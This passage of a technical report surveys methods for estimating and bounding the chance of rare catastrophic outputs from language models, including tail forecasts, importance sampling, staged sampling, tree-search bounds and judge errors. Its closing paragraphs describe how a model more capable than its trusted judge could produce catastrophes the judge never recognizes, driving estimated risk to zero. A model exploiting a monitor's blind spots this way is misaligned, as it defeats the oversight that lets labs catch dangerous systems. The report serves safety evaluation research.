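Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about flight software. If the acceptable chance of failure is 1 in a billion for a 10-hour flight, a tester with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years. They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing would take only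 16 days.

Language models seem to fit this exception, since a lab can run many copies in parallel without waiting for users. But at 300 tests per output, the lab would need to generate far more text than it generates for all its customers combined. It would also need to write the prompts and grade the replies.

Fixing failures as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. Testing finds the common faults first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures. An AI company would face the same doubt each time it retrained a model.

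Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean test implies about the future. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance of getting through t more hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If we count outputs instead of hours, a lab with 10,000 clean tests has an even chance that the next 10,000 outputs are all clean, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance that the next billion are.

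This is a very pessimistic estimate, and it depends on the observer's starting point. Someone who already had good reason to think a model incapable of catastrophic harm would be far more confident after the same test, but nearly all of that confidence would come from what they believed beforehand. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who tests a system for 1,000 hours can expect a million hours without failure only if they more or less expected that before the test.

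A developer's track record is only modest evidence that its next model will meet its safety standard. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a company had released 10 models and all of them met the standard, the next would still have a 1 in 12 chance of missing it.

Some systems may still be very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. The evidence for that reliability came from running many copies for years, and a lab has no such record when it decides whether to release a new model.

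## Estimating the catastrophic tail directly

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the chance of that exact reply. A lab with access to these probabilities can learn more than it would by only scoring outputs as harmful or not. It might find that a model has a 1 in 10 million chance of giving a certain harmful answer, even though the model refused every time in testing.

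Several groups have used this kind of information to estimate the chance of rare harmful outputs without relying on the average harm rate. Their methods can find risks that ordinary testing would miss, but are much better at showing that a risk exists than that it is small.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with a prompt's *elicitation probability*, r, which is the chance that a reply to the prompt shows some unwanted behavior. Every prompt in a test can have an r too low to cause a failure, but some will still be much higher than others. Jones and colleagues use the highest values to predict the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment:

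1. Estimate r for each test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln r), which rises with r.

2. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: ln S(ψ) = cψ + d.

3. Extend the line to the score that only 1 prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives ψₙ = −(ln n + d)/c.

4. Convert this score back to a probability: rₙ = e^(−e^(−ψₙ)).

This amounts to assuming that the exponent in the highest probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 900 prompts, 1 in 90 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁹, and the riskiest has a probability of 10⁻⁶. Going from 90 prompts to 900 then shrinks the exponent by a third, from 9 to 6. If that pattern continues, the forecast is 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest of 9,000 prompts and 10^(−2.67), or about 1 in 460, for the riskiest of 90,000.

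Jones and colleagues tested the method on 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics, with 100,000 AI-written prompts for each. In most of the tests, r was the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. Calculating this takes only a single pass through the model, but it misses replies that give the same information in other words.

Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000.

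The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten. A valid 95% upper bound would be too low at most 5% of the time, so a lab could not rely on the forecasts as upper limits.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when a model answers each of n prompts once:

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ).

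This is closer to what the lab in the running example wants to know. Forecasts for up to 500,000 prompts, made from 1,000 test prompts, were off by an average factor of about 20. The chance of a catastrophic output could be high even when no single prompt was especially risky.

The method works only if the line stays straight far beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of prompt that turn out to be riskiest. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when deployment prompts differ from test prompts, and their deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as their tests.

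Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show how the second condition can fail in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. If a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low. They tried the method on toxic prompts from real users, measuring the chance that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

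They also find that the usual way of fitting the line to the top ten scores tends to make forecasts too high when the tail really is straight. This bias may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low less than half the time. It also suggests that the 34% shouldn't reassure a lab whose test is missing a dangerous kind of prompt.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the average squared error by a factor of about 60. The method seems unlikely to help with a kind of prompt that is also missing from the training data.

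### Sampling from a more harmful model

A lab can also sample many replies to each prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell and colleagues, begins by repeatedly asking small open models the same 313 harmful questions from StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. The table compares the model's reply when it always picks the most likely next token with 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

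| Model | Prompts with a harmful reply, likeliest tokens only | Prompts with at least one in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from mistakes by the AI judge. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, that alone would give 63% of prompts at least one flagged reply. But if its false alarm rate was the same for all five models, false alarms could account for at most 17.9% of prompts for any model, because that is the share flagged for Olmo 3. Most of the increase for the two Llama models and Qwen would then be real.

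Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce this with *importance sampling*, a standard technique for rare events. They alter the model's internal activations to create a variant that gives harmful replies more often, sample from the variant, and correct for the difference. Let P(x) be the chance that the original model gives reply x, and Q(x) the chance that the variant does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge classifies x as harmful and 0 otherwise.

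1. The original model's chance of a harmful reply is the sum of P(x) × h(x) over all possible replies.

2. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) doesn't change the sum, so it also equals the sum of Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x).

3. This is the expected value of [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x) for a reply from the variant.

4. The mean of [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x) over any number of sampled replies therefore has the right expected value, which makes it an *unbiased* estimate.

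The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the reply's *weight*. Step 2 requires that the variant can give every harmful reply the original can, since Q(x) would be zero for any it couldn't give. Blending the variant with the original model is one way to guarantee that it can.

Suppose the original model has a 1 in 50,000 chance of giving a catastrophic reply to some prompt, and the variant has a 1 in 10 chance. If every catastrophic reply is 5,000 times as likely from the variant, each gets a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. A sample of 1,000 replies from the variant would contain about 100 catastrophic ones, so the estimate would be 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002, which matches the original model's 1 in 50,000 chance. The lab would need 50,000 replies from the original model to expect one catastrophic reply.

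The savings are smaller in practice because weights vary from reply to reply. For most prompts they could check, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. The comparison left out prompts for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply, so it provides little evidence about much smaller probabilities.

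An unbiased estimate can also be too low nearly every time. Suppose half of the original model's 1 in 50,000 chance comes from a second kind of catastrophe, which the variant produces only once in a million replies. A sample of 1,000 replies would miss it 99.9% of the time, and the estimate would be about half the true value. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, one reply with a weight of 10 would make the estimate about 500 times too high. These errors cancel out on average, but as with the measured average, that doesn't help a lab that runs the test once.

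### Innocent rewording

Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok 3, reword 309 of the questions 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. The chance of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance from about 1 in a million to 19%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

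An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a request. Even if Phi-4's chance were zero for the other 24 rewordings of that question, its average over all 26 versions would be about 0.7%, almost 8,000 times the figure for the original wording.

The lab's claim is about prompts drawn at random, so the lab would have to repeat the procedure for many prompts and average the results. As with repeated answers, this would still leave uncertainty about the prompts the lab never drew, and the rewording results suggest that those prompts could matter a great deal.

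Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues can also use estimates for individual prompts in place of the probability of one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded prompts to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the prompts at random, which would normally put rewordings of the same question in both groups. Predicting the risk from new questions would be a harder test.

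### Sampling the original model in stages

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the harmful variant by devoting more of the sampling budget to replies that seem to be going wrong. The original model starts many replies to one prompt and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the program groups similar partial replies, copies those in small groups and drops some from large ones. It then adjusts the weights so each group's total weight stays the same.

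For example, suppose a model has written 100 partial replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them seem to be heading toward harm. The program might continue with 50 copies from each group. Each copy from the suspicious group would then have a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and each copy from the other group would have a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. If five of the suspicious copies and none of the others ended in harm, the estimated chance of harm would be 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

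The estimate is unbiased however the program groups the drafts, but a poor grouping makes it unreliable. Liu and colleagues got their best results when they grouped early drafts by the model's internal activations and later drafts by the judge's score.

They also tested Angell and colleagues' method. On one story prompt, ordinary sampling gave a 1.24 in 100,000 chance of a toxic story. Averaged over 40 runs, the estimate from importance sampling was 35% higher than this, and the estimates from the best versions of their own method were 1% to 4% off. This difference means little, because the reference figure comes from about a million samples, which included only about 13 toxic stories, so its own standard error is about 28%. Every method's estimates also typically varied from run to run by more than the probability itself.

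In a second test with clearer results, Liu and colleagues prepared each method for one definition of toxicity and then reused the samples with a broader definition. The error from importance sampling grew from 3% to 58%, and its estimate was too low, because the variant had been tuned to the old definition and rarely produced the stories that only the new one counted as toxic. The staged method's errors stayed between 1% and 14%. A lab that expects to revise its definition of catastrophe has a good reason to prefer samples from the original model.

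### Estimating events that no one has seen

The methods so far work best when someone can get the model, or a variant of it, to produce the harmful output. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes using the model's internal structure to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, without finding any input that causes one. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active for 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

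The weak point is independence. If the same inputs activate all 20 features, the chance is 1 in 100.

The Center's simplest concrete method describes the activations in each layer of a neural network with a bell curve and works out how the next layer transforms it. The curve for the last layer then gives a probability of catastrophe. The Center considers this framework fundamentally flawed because it doesn't keep track of how different layers are related. If a network computes the same complicated yes/no quantity twice and checks whether the answers match, they always will, but the method could treat them as two independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of a match. The Center acknowledged that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

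Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned the problem into a benchmark for *low-probability estimation*. The task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1],

where x is a random input, M(x) is the model's output and C equals 1 if the output has the property of interest. In their experiments, the model always picks its likeliest next token, and the event is that this is one particular rare token. Ordinary sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

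One method in the benchmark splits each internal activation into a part that favors the rare token and a remainder, then recombines the parts from different inputs. With 10,000 activations, this gives 100 million combinations. The method again assumes that the parts are independent, and it tends to overestimate the rarest events when they aren't. Importance sampling over inputs can underestimate them, because it often finds no input that triggers the token and returns zero.

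*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, a 1-in-a-billion event could be split into nine successive steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance. At each step, the program keeps the activations that come closest to producing the rare token, copies them, and varies the copies slightly. The method uses a curve fitted to the model's ordinary activations, so the estimate can be wrong if that curve fits the tail badly.

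They also propose a better way to score estimates. If q is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the penalty is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p̂.

The penalty is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the penalty for guessing too low relative to guessing too high. If ε is negligible, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high when α is 1.5, and nearly five times the penalty when α is 2.

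The choice of penalty changes which method does best. With equal penalties, Parulekar and Liu's method had the lowest loss on two of the three models and was about level with the recombination method on the third. With α at 2, which penalizes underestimates more, the recombination method did best because it tends to overestimate. A lab worried about catastrophe should probably penalize underestimates more, since an estimate that is too low could lead it to release a dangerous model.

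All of these results come from models with one to four layers, inputs made of unrelated tokens, and events that consist of a single token, whereas a catastrophic reply depends on a long sequence of tokens. Even in this simple setting, the true probabilities are hard to establish. Wu and Hilton based their reference figures on about 4.3 billion inputs, in which a one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times. Parulekar and Liu say their method estimates risk but doesn't formally certify safety.

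### Lower and upper bounds

A safety claim requires an upper bound on the chance of catastrophe, but the certificates produced by two recent methods are most informative about the lower bound.

In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) certify whole conversations instead of single replies. Their framework, C3LLM, links about 100 related questions for each of 68 harmful goals and draws random sequences from them. In some versions, the next question depends on whether the model refused the last one. They sampled 50 conversations for each goal and type of sequence, had GPT-4o judge the replies, and calculated 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals.

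For cybercrime, DeepSeek-R1's median interval under one type of sequence was 72% to 94%. This is strong evidence that the model was unsafe in such conversations, if the judge was right. Amazon's Nova Premier had the safest result in the study, an interval of 0% to 7.1%. With 50 conversations, the upper limit of a two-sided interval can't be lower than 7.1%, even if every conversation is harmless.

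Nazeri and colleagues go further and calculate a lower bound on the chance of a harmful reply, with no sampling error. They treat all possible replies to a prompt as a tree, in which each branch is a token with a known probability. A search program follows the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. Once a partial reply is harmful, they count every continuation as harmful too, so the program can add the probability of that partial reply to a running total. The true chance of harm can't be lower than this total, even if much of the tree is unexplored.

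In one test, a small Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. The search showed that the chance of a harmful reply was at least 1 in 2.4 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful replies and gave an upper bound of 5.2%, so the true chance could be anywhere between the two. In a similar test of Phi-4, the lower bound was about 1 in 44 trillion and the upper bound was 26%. The upper bounds are so high partly because the budget was only 1,000 tokens, enough for about 70 replies in the first test and 12 in the second.

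In principle, the same tree could give an upper bound with no sampling error, equal to 1 minus the total probability of the complete replies that the judge has found harmless. For a bound of 1 in 50,000, those replies would have to make up 99.998% of the total probability. This is rarely practical for long replies because they can vary in so many ways.

Importance sampling also gives a lower bound on the true probability. The estimate is never negative and its expected value is the true probability, so dividing the estimate by 20 gives a 95% lower limit, just as it did for a single harm score. If the estimate is 1 in 50,000, we can be 95% confident that the true chance is at least 1 in a million.

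There is no similar shortcut to an upper bound. Suppose the lab draws 10,000 replies from a harmful variant and finds no catastrophe. Without an assumption about which replies are catastrophic, it can't claim a lower limit than it could from 10,000 clean replies by the original model:

1. Rank all possible replies by the ratio Q(x)/P(x), starting with those that the variant neglects most. Take replies from the top of the list until the original model's total chance of giving one of them is p₀.

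2. The variant's total chance of giving one of these replies is at most p₀. Both models' probabilities add up to 1 over all replies, and these are the replies for which the variant's share is smallest relative to the original's.

3. If these are the catastrophic replies, 10,000 samples from the variant will miss them all with a probability of at least (1 − p₀)^10,000. That is also the chance of a clean result from the original model when its catastrophe probability is p₀.

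The lab would therefore still be unable to support a figure lower than about 1 in 3,340. A harmful variant can support a lower figure only if the lab has good reason to think the variant produces the relevant catastrophes more often than the original does.

### Assumptions and errors by the judge

Unlike Markov's inequality, the direct methods don't need the true average, but most of them need an assumption about where the harm is.

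| Method | What it needs for an accurate result | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Markov's inequality | an upper limit on the true average | upper bound |
| Forecast from the riskiest prompts (Jones and colleagues) | a straight tail, and a test that includes the riskiest kinds of prompt | estimate |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | a variant that often produces every important kind of harm | estimate and 95% lower bound |
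| Sampling in stages (Liu and colleagues) | drafts that show early signs of harm | estimate |
| Low-probability estimation (Parulekar and Liu) | a good description of rare internal activations | estimate |
| Conversation certificates (Wang and colleagues) | independent conversations of the kind the claim covers | 95% lower and upper bounds |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | partial replies that stay harmful however they continue | certain lower bound |

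Most of these methods also need the model's internal activations or token probabilities, which outside evaluators often can't access, but Wang and colleagues' method needs only the model's replies.

Every method in the table relies on something to recognize harm, and better sampling can't correct its mistakes. Let s be the share of catastrophic outputs that a judge catches and f the share of other outputs that it flags by mistake. The chance that the judge flags an output is then

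s × p + f × (1 − p).

An unbiased method estimates how often the judge flags an output instead of p, the true chance of a catastrophic output. If p is 1 in 50,000 and the judge catches every catastrophe but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other outputs, the estimate will settle near 1 in 980. That is about 51 times too high, and 98% of the flags will be false alarms.

False alarms can make a lower bound too high. Nazeri and colleagues used a list of forbidden words as the judge in three of their four experiments. The list flagged one reply that warned that hacking a neighbor's Wi-Fi is illegal and then named a common network-analysis package. The lower bound for that prompt is certain to hold only for the chance that a reply contains a listed word. Few replies are flagged, so people can usually fix this kind of error by rereading them.

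Catastrophes that the judge misses can make an upper bound too low, and they are harder to fix because no one knows which unflagged outputs to reread. If the lab knew that its judge caught at least half of all catastrophes, it could double its upper bound, from 1 in 3,340 to 1 in 1,670. To learn that, it would need examples of catastrophic outputs. A harmful variant of the model could supply some, although they might be easier to recognize than the ones the original model would produce.

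The problem gets worse if the model is more capable than its judge. The Alignment Research Center's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model check the stronger one, with more time and the chance to question it. If the weaker model has some chance of recognizing each kind of catastrophe, the estimate may be too low but can still reveal a dangerous model. But if it can never recognize some catastrophes, and the stronger model knows which ones, the estimated risk could be zero however many outputs the lab samples. The Markov bound would also be too low, because the judge would give those outputs low harm scores.
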